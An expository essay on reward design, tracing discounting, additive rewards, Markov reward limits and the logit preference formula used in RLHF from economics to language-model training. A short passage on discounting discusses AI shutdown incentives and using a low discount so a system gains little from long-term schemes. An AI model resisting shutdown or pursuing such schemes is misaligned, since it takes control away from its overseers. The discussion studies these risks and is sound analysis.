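Pitis gives the example of a walker on one of three parallel paths along a cliff, who can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. He assigns utilities to the possible walks that seem reasonable and satisfy the axioms, but no fixed γ can reproduce them with one state for each path. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other walks give the remaining two values of −30 and −20, which reverses the order Pitis gave them.

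A fixed γ causes fewer problems if the agent finds the best policy. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its correct value and keeps it optimal. The same reward function may still rank inferior policies incorrectly. Real agents rarely find the best policy, so a developer who compares two imperfect agents by their discounted scores may choose the worse one. As alternatives to a single fixed γ, *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes a discount that depends on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines more general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

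### Language models and the end of the episode

Language-model training often doesn't need a discount. An answer has a last token, so the total reward is finite and γ can be 1, which Pitis describes as the traditional choice for tasks that end. OpenAI used no discount when it trained InstructGPT. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning models, needs no γ in its basic form. It compares an answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt, and gives every token in the answer the same credit.

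Discounting each token would distort the objective, because the reward usually comes at the end. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer with a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 at the first token if it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.14 if it is 2,000 tokens long. A 200-token answer with a 20 percent chance of being right would then beat a 2,000-token answer that is certainly right. If the answer earns a penalty instead, the model could shrink the discounted penalty by making the answer longer. A developer who wants shorter answers can subtract a stated amount from the reward for each token, which is easier to understand and adjust.

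The learning algorithm can introduce a similar decay even when γ is 1. Some algorithms use a second parameter, λ, to estimate how much each token contributed. They pass information from the final reward back over k tokens with a weight of (γλ)^k. At the common setting λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.6 percent after 100 tokens. In 2025 Yufeng Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance argued that this decay contributes to failures in training on long chains of reasoning, and they set λ to 1 for the part of the system that learns to predict rewards.

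When γ is 1, the important decision about time is where the episode ends. Every reward up to the last token counts fully, and later consequences count only if the score includes a prediction of them. An answer that pleases a user today and misleads them next month can therefore score well, and changing γ would not correct this.

### Discounting on purpose

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose utilitarianism Ramsey followed, thought the future should be given less weight only because it is less certain. This uncertainty can justify an exactly exponential discount. If a process has a constant probability h of ending after each step, a reward k steps away arrives with probability (1 − h)^k, so maximising expected undiscounted reward is the same as discounting with γ = 1 − h.

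If γ is read as a survival probability, it has to match a believable risk. In one illustration, Ramsey discounted utility by about 0.7 percent a year, which halves its weight every hundred years. As a survival probability, that rate gives humanity an even chance of dying out each century. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 would mean an average remaining life of ten seconds.

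If the risk is unknown, a constant discount is wrong. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent per step, the chance of surviving 500 steps is about 50 percent, whereas a constant risk of 1 percent would make it 0.7 percent. The correct weights fall by a smaller proportion per step as the delay grows, but the agent can remain time-consistent, because each step it survives is evidence that the risk is zero.

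Using a fixed γ to represent the risk also removes any incentive to reduce it. With a reward of 1 per step and a 1 percent risk of ending at each step, the expected total is 100, and halving the risk would raise it to 200. An agent that models the ending as an event would give up a lot to halve that risk, while an agent with a fixed γ has no reason to. This is a fault for a government, since preventing wars is a good use of money, but it could be an advantage for an AI system that people may need to switch off.

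Frederick and colleagues find Derek Parfit's argument for impatience the most compelling. Parfit held that people may care less about their distant future because their later selves will share fewer of their present hopes and plans. This might excuse someone who saves too little for old age. But it gives no reason to care less about other people who will be alive then, so it cannot justify a discount in a system that serves the public.

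A developer may also want a short-sighted system for safety, because a system that gives almost no weight to next year has little to gain from a scheme that takes a year. The developer can defend a low γ for this reason without believing that next year matters less. But a low γ alone does not reliably produce such a system. Training can change a model's impatience by accident, as the risk-averse character training did, and a large enough delayed reward can still outweigh the discount.

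A low γ also reduces the weight of delayed harm. At γ = 0.99, damage of 10,000 that occurs 1,000 steps later counts as only 0.43, so the system would cause it for an immediate reward of 1. Developers could avoid this by having people or a separate model predict the long-term harm of each action, then subtracting that harm, undiscounted, from the immediate reward. The system would then gain little from long-term plans of its own but would still be penalized for the lasting damage that the evaluators foresee.

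## Adding rewards across time and across goals

A discount factor sets how much each reward counts. Adding the discounted rewards together relies on a separate assumption, called *additive separability*, that total value is a sum of parts, each valued without regard to the others.

Suppose that a medicine cures an infection only if the patient takes both of its doses. The second dose is worth a lot to a patient who took the first and nothing to one who didn't, so it has no fixed value that a sum could use. A coin flip shows the problem. Under plan A, the patient takes both doses on heads and neither on tails. Under plan B, the patient takes only the first dose on heads and only the second on tails. Both plans give the patient a 50 percent chance of taking each dose, so a sum must rate them equally, but plan A cures the patient half the time and plan B never does. If V(1,1) is the value of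 taking both doses, V(1,0) of taking only the first, and so on, additivity requires

V(1,1) + V(0,0) = V(1,0) + V(0,1).

With the medicine, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The same test applies to anything people might add up, such as years of consumption, steps of a task or qualities of an answer.

### Additive demand and Deaton's objection

Additivity lets economists split a large problem into smaller ones. A planner who adds up utility year by year can ignore past consumption, because it doesn't affect how future options rank. For a shopper with additive utility, the best quantity of each good depends only on its own price and on how much an extra pound of income is worth to the shopper.

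Additivity helps even more when economists estimate demand from data. Deaton's *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences* (1974) used data on 37 goods from 1954 to 1970. The quantity bought of each good can respond to the price of every good, which makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 responses, far too many to estimate separately from so little data. Under additivity, an economist can calculate all of them from the goods' shares of spending, their 37 responses to income and one further number.

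Additive models were standard by then. In *Additive Preferences* (1960), Houthakker had derived what two versions of additivity imply for demand and compared the two using data. Later tests rejected additivity, but economists blamed its crude treatment of how one good's price affects sales of another. They accepted this flaw because such effects are usually small and hard to measure. Deaton showed that additivity also distorts the effects of income and of a good's own price, which demand studies are mainly meant to measure.

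Let utility be v₁(q₁) + v₂(q₂) + …, where qᵢ is the quantity of good i. The shopper buys each good until its marginal utility equals λpᵢ, where pᵢ is the price and λ is the marginal utility of money. If good i takes a small share of the budget, a 1 percent rise in pᵢ hardly changes λ, so the good's marginal utility must rise by about 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in income lowers λ by ω percent, so the marginal utility of every good must fall by ω percent. In both cases, the curvature of vᵢ determines how much the quantity changes. If the price rise cuts purchases of good i by x percent, the income rise therefore increases them by about ωx percent, and ω is the same for every good.

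Additive models typically put ω at about 2. A 1 percent rise in any good's price must then cut purchases of it by half as much as a 1 percent rise in income increases them. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1910 that price and income responses are proportional in this way, but Deaton found no evidence that they are.

Deaton's example is rail travel in Britain, which declined although incomes rose, because fares rose faster than other prices. Suppose that incomes and relative fares both rise by 2 percent a year, and that each 1 percent rise in fares cuts travel by 1.5 percent while each 1 percent rise in income adds 0.5 percent. Travel then falls by 2 percent a year. An additive model with ω = 2 can match this decline only if a 1 percent rise in income *cuts* travel by 2 percent and a 1 percent rise in fares *increases* it by 1 percent. A good that people buy more of when its price rises is called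 a Giffen good, and real examples are very rare. When Deaton fitted a common additive model to his data, almost a quarter of the 37 goods came out as Giffen goods.

The fixed ratio comes from the formula, not from the shoppers' behavior, so additivity is a crucial assumption in Solow's sense. Deaton concluded that if demand models need additive preferences to be consistent with utility theory, "the price is too high".

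A common fix for consumption over time is *habit formation*, in which utility depends on how consumption compares with what the person is used to. If utility is ln(cₜ − 0.5cₜ₋₁), consuming 100 this year gives a utility of 3.9 after a year at 100, but only 3.2 after a year at 150. The total is still a sum over years, but the planner must treat last year's consumption as part of the present situation. AI researchers use a similar fix.

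### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this is true, adding rewards over time is harmless, because a designer can always find rewards whose sum represents the goal.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is one particular way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that fits the desired behaviour and −1 for any other. But the designer must then know the right behaviour in advance. A reward function that correctly identifies the best policy may also rank imperfect policies wrongly, as Pitis found for a fixed discount factor.

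Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. Their first four axioms are those of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: the ranking covers every pair of gambles, though it may rate them equal.
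- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms give each complete history a utility, and the designer can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes. However, that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Standard algorithms need a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that adding an experience t to the front of any two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and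 1. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has a form like the one Pitis derived,

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is the rest of the history.

The medicine example violates the fifth axiom. Taking a single dose is no better than skipping it, so the difference in value is 0. Under the axiom, adding a dose to the start of both histories should multiply this difference by γ(t) and leave it at 0, but the difference rises to 1.

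People can also reject the other axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent a goal that includes incomparable values. For example, someone may think that neither of two outcomes is better, but that they are not equally good either.

The independence axiom rules out limits on averages. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit with an average delay of at most 10 minutes. Plan A earns 1 with a delay of 10 minutes, plan B earns 5 with a delay of 15, and plan C earns 0 with a delay of 5. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if the company uses C half the time, using B for the other half earns an average of 2.5 with an average delay of 10 minutes, while using A earns only 0.5. The company now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A hard limit on the probability of a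 catastrophe violates independence in the same way, so a designer who thinks such limits are right has a reason to doubt the axiom.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, an agent with two available actions must take a different one in each of two states. For example, a robot visits two rooms in turn, each with a red and a blue button, and must press a different colour in each room.

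| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue | yes | r₁(red) + r₂(blue) |
| blue, red | yes | r₁(blue) + r₂(red) |
| red, red | no | r₁(red) + r₂(red) |
| blue, blue | no | r₁(blue) + r₂(blue) |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs contain the same four rewards. The acceptable behaviours therefore cannot both outscore the unacceptable ones. If the designer gives 1 point for red in room 1 and 1 for blue in room 2, "red, blue" scores 2 but "blue, red" scores 0, while each unacceptable behaviour scores 1. A discount factor doesn't help, because it multiplies all the rewards in room 2 by the same number.

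Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward function that expressed them, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. But for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, yet no single function works in all of them.

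The repair resembles habit formation. If the robot's state in room 2 includes the colour it pressed in room 1, the designer can reward it for pressing a different colour. Whether the reward hypothesis holds for a task therefore depends on what the state includes.

### Risk and several goals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider common goals such as caution, for example preferring a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. To express this caution, a designer needs new rewards whose total is a concave function of the old total. They prove that this is impossible in general if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5. If the old and new totals rank every possible sequence of events the same way, one must be a straight-line function of the other. This rules out power, exponential and quadratic utility.

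The fixed discount factor matters here. Bowling and colleagues allow it to vary, and exponential utility of an undiscounted total then fits their formula. If x is the next payment and G the total of all later payments,

1 − e^(−α(x + G)) = (1 − e^(−αx)) + e^(−αx) · (1 − e^(−αG)).

The first term on the right is the reward for the payment, and e^(−αx) acts as the discount factor if x is not negative. With α = 0.01 and two payments of $100, the total is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, the utility of $200. Power utility has no such formula, because the agent's choices among further gambles depend on how much it already has. Exponential utility lacks this dependence, which is again convenient but makes it a poor model of people.

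Skalse and Abate also prove that a single Markov reward can replace several goals only if the overall aim is a weighted sum of them. A single Markov reward therefore can't represent the aim of making the lowest of the goals' totals as high as possible, since an agent with that aim may need to collect whichever reward it has less of so far. It also can't represent giving one goal strict priority, or maximising one goal subject to a minimum for another.

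Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state from which the agent can't return, but no single reward function works in all environments because those states differ between them. Specialised algorithms exist for many of these aims, so the limits apply to a single Markov reward and not to reinforcement learning in general.

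### What a weighted sum cannot choose

A weighted sum is nevertheless the usual way to combine several rewards in language-model training, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026). It is a special case of additivity in which each further point on a goal always adds the same amount. This excludes some reasonable compromises:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Weighted sum (weights w and 1 − w) | Sum of square roots |
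|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. But C has the highest sum of square roots. This objective is still additive, because each goal's curve is independent of the other goal.

Whether missing C matters depends on what the designer is trying to achieve. A coin flip between A and B averages 0.5 on both goals, which is better than C, so a designer who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by ignoring C. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) distinguishes between scoring the averages and averaging the scores. If the score is a sum of square roots, the coin flip gets 1.41 under the first method but only 1 under the second, while C gets 1.34 under both. With a weighted sum, the two methods give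 the same result, which *gTLO* (2022) gives as one reason why weighted sums fit easily into standard algorithms.

A delivery company may care mostly about averages over thousands of trips, but for a chatbot, each answer matters. Giving half the users a dangerous answer and half a useless one is worse than giving everyone an acceptable one.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in language-model training, where fixed weights can miss good trade-offs. They adjust the weights during training and report better results across the objectives, in fewer training steps, than with fixed weights.

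### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best argument for addition as a value claim is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns adding up what is good for different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its premises as follows:

- What is good for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
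- What is good overall satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the *ex-ante Pareto* principle; a prospect is a gamble over outcomes.)

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1, and let W(a, b) be the overall value when Ann has a and Bob has b, with W(0, 0) = 0. In one prospect, a coin flip gives Ann a and Bob b on heads, and both get 0 on tails. In another, only Ann gains on heads and only Bob gains on tails. Each person faces the same gamble in both prospects, so the Pareto principle implies that they are equally good:

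½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

For Ann, having a for sure is as good as having a probability a of getting 1, so W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and therefore

W(a, b) = a·W(1, 0) + b·W(0, 1).

If overall value also doesn't depend on who has which level of wellbeing, everyone's utility goes on the same scale with equal weight.

Amartya Sen objected that these utilities describe attitudes to risk and need not measure wellbeing. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, the theorem's sum is higher when two people get 5 units of wellbeing each (4.47) than when one gets 10 and the other gets none (3.16), although total wellbeing is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the link to utilitarianism, but they start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options. Without that assumption, Sen's objection seems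 right. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine how to convert wellbeing into utility before adding.

The main objection to the premises is about fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a treatment that only one of them can have. An equally weighted sum of their utilities is no higher for a coin flip than for giving the treatment to Ann. In 1967 Peter Diamond argued that the coin flip is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". If he is right, overall value violates independence. Likewise, an AI system that allocates a scarce resource by maximising such a sum has no reason to let people take turns.

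A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. *Fairness and risk attitudes* describes this reply as partly right, but notes that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. The reply also gives up part of what made the simple sum over final outcomes attractive, because the value of an outcome now depends on how it came about.

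Skalse and Abate compare their own theorem to Harsanyi's, with rewards in place of people. The mathematics is similar, but the justification doesn't carry over to the qualities of a single answer. Suppose half of one model's answers are both helpful and safe and the other half are neither, while half of another model's answers are helpful but dangerous and the other half are safe but useless. Both models are helpful half the time and safe half the time, so the equivalent of the Pareto principle would rate them equally. Most developers would prefer the first model, because an answer has to be helpful and safe at once, much as the patient has to take both doses. The principle is more plausible for separate people, though someone who dislikes inequality may still prefer that Ann and Bob share the same luck. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a much better argument for adding up benefits to different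 users than for adding up the qualities of an answer.

### Non-additive rewards for language models

Developers often grade open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model checks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes sums and averages as the default way to combine the results, and shows that equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Suppose the judge model gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. Meeting the first then adds four times as much to the reward. The paper's method reduces these differences by cutting off scores beyond the typical high and low values in the current group of answers.

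Like *CARE*, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the summed reward only if an answer meets certain conditions. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Oddly, an answer with essential scores of 1 and 0.7 keeps its reward, while one with 0.9 and 0.9 gets nothing.

Criteria can also depend on one another. If a medical answer gives the wrong diagnosis, a clear explanation of that diagnosis should earn little credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and uses the graph to adjust each criterion's score before adding the scores together.

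In *C-MORAL* (2026), language models modify molecules to improve several properties while preserving each molecule's basic structure. Training on an average of the scores improved the easy properties too much and sacrificed others, including similarity to the original structure. Combining the scores non-linearly kept all the properties within safe limits and made training more stable.

The value of an answer can depend on the model's other answers. Suppose some users want short answers and others want long ones, and each user receives the best of several attempts by their own standard. The model should then produce a mixture. In an experiment in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), a standard method that scores answers one at a time produced only medium-length answers, while a model trained on a non-linear objective could serve both groups. This required only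 a small change to the algorithm, replacing the reward with an estimate of the objective's slope.

Non-additive objectives are harder to optimize when rewards build up over many steps. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) explains that dynamic programming's step-by-step calculation no longer works when the score is a non-linear function of the total rewards. The agent must then track the reward it has accumulated so far, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* points out that it may need this information even after training. This is a problem if the rewards come from human raters or equipment available only during training.

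The running totals also enlarge the problem. *AETDICE* (2026) adds one dimension to the state for each goal that enters the score non-linearly. With three such goals, dividing each total into ten levels multiplies the number of states by 1,000. The networks need not grow much, but a fixed dataset has to cover many more states.

Some non-additive objectives can still be calculated step by step. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends this method to other ways of combining rewards. For example, an algorithm can find the lowest reward in an episode by working backwards, at each step taking the smaller of the next reward and the lowest reward after it.

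Adding rewards across time imposes little restriction when a language model writes a single answer. The model's state is the whole text so far, so it contains the history that the robot in room 2 lacked, and a reward at the end can be any function of the complete answer. An agent that works for days and discards old parts of its record loses this advantage. It has to store whatever the objective requires, such as how much of a budget it has spent or which doses a patient has already taken.

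## The logit choice formula and the single reward model

Before developers can add, discount or transform a language model's rewards, they need a score for each answer. In RLHF, they get these scores by fitting the logit choice formula to people's comparisons of answers. They pool comparisons from many raters and fit the formula as though one person had made them all. Both steps are convenient, but economists have long criticised versions of them.

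### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that a rater's impression of answer i is rᵢ + Gᵢ, where rᵢ is the answer's score and Gᵢ is random noise, and that the rater picks the answer with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The logit formula instead requires noise from the *Gumbel distribution*, in which the probability of a value below x is e^(−e^(−x)).

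If G has this distribution, e^(−G) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. Multiplying it by e^(−r) gives the waiting time for an event that happens e^r times a minute. The answer with the highest total has the shortest wait, so the rater picks the answer whose event comes first. If one event happens three times a minute on average and another happens once, the more frequent one comes first with probability 3/4. In general,

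P(i) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + …).

With two answers, this reduces to the formula that RLHF uses for comparisons.

For pairs, the exact shape of the noise hardly affects the predictions. Normal noise, rescaled to match, gives probabilities within about one percentage point of the logit formula's. The relative difference is larger for lopsided pairs. When one answer leads by five points, the weaker answer's chance of being chosen is 7 in 1,000 under the logit formula and less than 2 in 1,000 under normal noise.

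Gumbel noise saves a lot of computation when there are more than two options. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, explains that normal noise gives no simple formula in that case, and that with more than four options the computation was impractical in standard estimation. He called the logit model "particularly appealing in applications because of computational advantages" and because it is consistent with utility maximisation. He also warned that the model could be used "(misused)" without thinking about any theory of choice. Computers can now simulate choices under almost any noise distribution, so the original reason for preferring Gumbel noise largely no longer applies.

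### Several inventions of one formula

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the two-option formula in 1929, to rate chess players who had not all played one another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, apparently without knowing Zermelo's paper, for experiments in which judges compare treatments in pairs. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for many options from an axiom about choice, without assuming any noise.

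McFadden credits Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block with introducing economists to the results of the psychologists Thurstone and Luce in 1960, and in Access Magazine he named Thurstone, Marschak and Luce as his own sources. *Probabilising the consumer* dates economists' own probabilistic models of the consumer to the 1930s. McFadden's main paper on the method, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated in 1972 and appeared in print in 1974. John Rust extended the approach to decisions over time in a 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines.

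In AI, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a similar formula differently in 2008. They were using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that matched the drivers' average behaviour, because it assumed least beyond the data. A route's probability is then proportional to e raised to its reward. The result closely resembles Rust's model, but the derivation does not use random utility, so this looks like a parallel invention.

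Paul Christiano and colleagues brought the formula into RLHF in 2017, when they trained simulated robots from people's comparisons of short video clips. They cited Bradley and Terry, and Luce, so the formula seems to have reached RLHF through statistics and psychology. Calling it borrowed from economics is only partly right. Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the formula to allow for careless mistakes in easy cases, by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. With a lead of five points, the better clip then wins 94 percent of comparisons instead of 99 percent.

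### The red bus and the blue bus

Under Luce's axiom, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The logit formula has this property because the odds of i against j are e^(rᵢ − rⱼ), regardless of the other options. Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that this gives absurd results when two options are nearly identical. Blavatskyy (2023) restates the objection in its best-known form, in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and a city then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color.

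| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, according to the logit formula | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, if colour doesn't matter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

According to the formula, a third of car drivers switch to the bus because the city bought some red paint.

The mistake is to treat a commuter's feelings about the red bus as unrelated to their feelings about the blue one. Any noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, whether Gumbel or not, gives each of three equally good options a one-third chance of being chosen. McFadden notes the same drawback in simple models with normal noise, and in any model that uses only average scores and ignores how similar the options are.

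Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the logit model "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity" but said it has a property that is "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a model with normally distributed noise that can be correlated across similar options, and showed how to compute it.

Another remedy, the *mixed logit model*, applies the formula separately to people with different tastes and then averages the results. Suppose half the commuters give the car 5 points and each bus 0, and the other half do the reverse. The car's share is 50 percent before the red bus arrives and 49.5 percent afterwards. The formula still holds within each group, but the population no longer satisfies IIA.

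### What the formula assumes about pairs

IIA can do harm even when a rater sees only two answers and has no third option to be distracted by, because the formula still links different pairs to one another. If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. The formula also implies that equal score gaps produce equal agreement among raters, however similar or different the two answers are.

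Here is a case where that fails. Half the raters like short answers and half like long ones. A short answer therefore ties with a long one, and so does the same short answer with a spelling mistake, because few people would give up their preferred length over one misspelt word. But 99 percent of raters prefer the clean short answer to the misspelt one. By the rule for odds, the clean answer should then beat the long one 99 percent of the time. No scores fit all three comparisons, and the best compromise looks like this:

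| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clean short over misspelt short | 99% | 81% |
| Clean short over long | 50% | 68% |
| Long over misspelt short | 50% | 68% |

The ranking is reasonable, but the fitted formula understates an almost unanimous judgement and implies a preference between lengths that the raters, as a group, don't have. These errors will also affect any result obtained by transforming the scores or adding them to others.

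### When raters choose from more than two answers

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the damage can be much greater when raters pick a favourite from a longer list. Suppose 60 percent of people want one type of answer and 40 percent want another, and the list has two answers of the popular type and one of the other. The popular answers split their supporters and get 30 percent each, while the other answer gets 40 percent, so the formula scores the less popular type higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If raters compared just one answer of each type, the popular type would score higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

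The error grows with the share of the list that the popular type already takes up. Xu and colleagues derive the support that a type of answer needs in order to get the higher score. If 80 percent of the listed answers are of that type, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Answers on the list | Support needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

Developers usually sample the list from the model they are training. As the model gets better at producing answers most people want, those answers compete with one another more often, and training can push the model back towards answers most people don't want.

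Xu and colleagues also tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, and simulated raters by prompting GPT-4 to favour a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent. When the training data consisted of pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, but the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher and predicted test comparisons worse than chance. The experiment used a single prompt and no human raters, but the same reversal follows from the arithmetic of split votes.

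The standard method avoids this failure by comparing answers in pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs, so similar answers did not take votes from each other. Some other methods fail even with pairs, including *inclusive learning*, which uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. In Xu and colleagues' example, 60 percent of people prefer an idea that the model can express in 10 ways, and the rest prefer an idea it can express in n ways. After training, the model expresses the popular idea with probability 15/(15 + n), which is 60 percent if n = 10 but 13 percent if n = 100. Longer messages have more possible wordings, so such a method would favour long answers even if most people wanted short ones.

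The same problem affects Rho and Lee's method for giving scores a meaningful zero, in which raters choose one answer from a list or reject them all. If 80 percent of raters would accept an answer when it is the only one listed, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. If the list has four nearly identical copies of that answer, each copy gets 20 percent of the choices and rejection gets the other 20 percent, so each copy's score falls to 0. Developers who use this method should remove near-duplicates first.

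### Many raters, one imaginary person

The noise in the formula can represent either a single person whose tastes vary at random or a population of people with fixed but different tastes. McFadden points out that the two can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so someone who only wants to predict how many people will take the bus can ignore the difference. But suppose 60 percent of comparisons favour answer A over answer B. This could mean that all the raters slightly prefer A and sometimes slip, or that 60 percent firmly prefer A and 40 percent firmly prefer B. The formula gives A a lead of 0.41 in both cases, although the second involves a real conflict between people.

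In economics, a *representative agent* is an imaginary person who stands for a whole population. According to McFadden's *Economic Choices* (2000), applied work before the 1960s usually treated the market as one such person's behaviour "writ large". Random utility models let economists study differences between people. A reward model uses the same mathematics to reduce many people's preferences to one set of scores.

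The best-known attack on the representative agent is Kirman (1992), *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* Macroeconomists wanted models of utility-maximising individuals with a single, stable equilibrium. Theorems from the 1970s showed that the usual assumptions about individuals do not guarantee such an equilibrium, so macroeconomists assumed that the whole economy behaved like one individual. Kirman argued that this assumption was "not simply an analytical convenience" and that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial".

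One of Kirman's objections is that a group of rational people need not behave like a rational person. In a standard example from voting theory, a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward model based on the logit formula gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

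Kirman also objected that a representative agent may stop representing the population when a policy affects people differently. A reward model has the same weakness if its users change. For example, a model fitted to programmers' comparisons may be a poor guide to what schoolchildren need, even if no individual's preferences have changed. And when a representative-agent model makes a wrong prediction, an economist cannot tell whether the theory of individual behaviour is wrong or the error comes from treating everyone as one person.

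Kirman's most striking objection is that the representative agent can prefer situation 1 to situation 2 when every person in the population prefers situation 2, even if the agent always makes the same choices as the population in total. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, using two people with fixed shares of total income. A utility function can therefore predict a group's behaviour correctly without measuring what is good for the group.

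The conditions that rule out such problems are very restrictive. Kirman mentions the case where everyone has the same preferences and spends each extra pound in the same proportions, whatever their income. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative agent can share the structure of the population's preferences only if utility is linear in what people receive and any parameter that differs between people enters as a separate, added term. People with power utility and different values of η do not meet this condition.

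### A large benefit to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example of what pooling can do. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. Low-income students would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while the others find the information a slight nuisance. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

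| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentions the grant | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Answer leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant gives five times as much average utility as leaving it out, but 80 percent of raters prefer the answer that leaves it out. The reward model therefore scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the benefit to low-income students were 2,000 instead of 20, the raters' comparisons would not change, so the scores would be the same.

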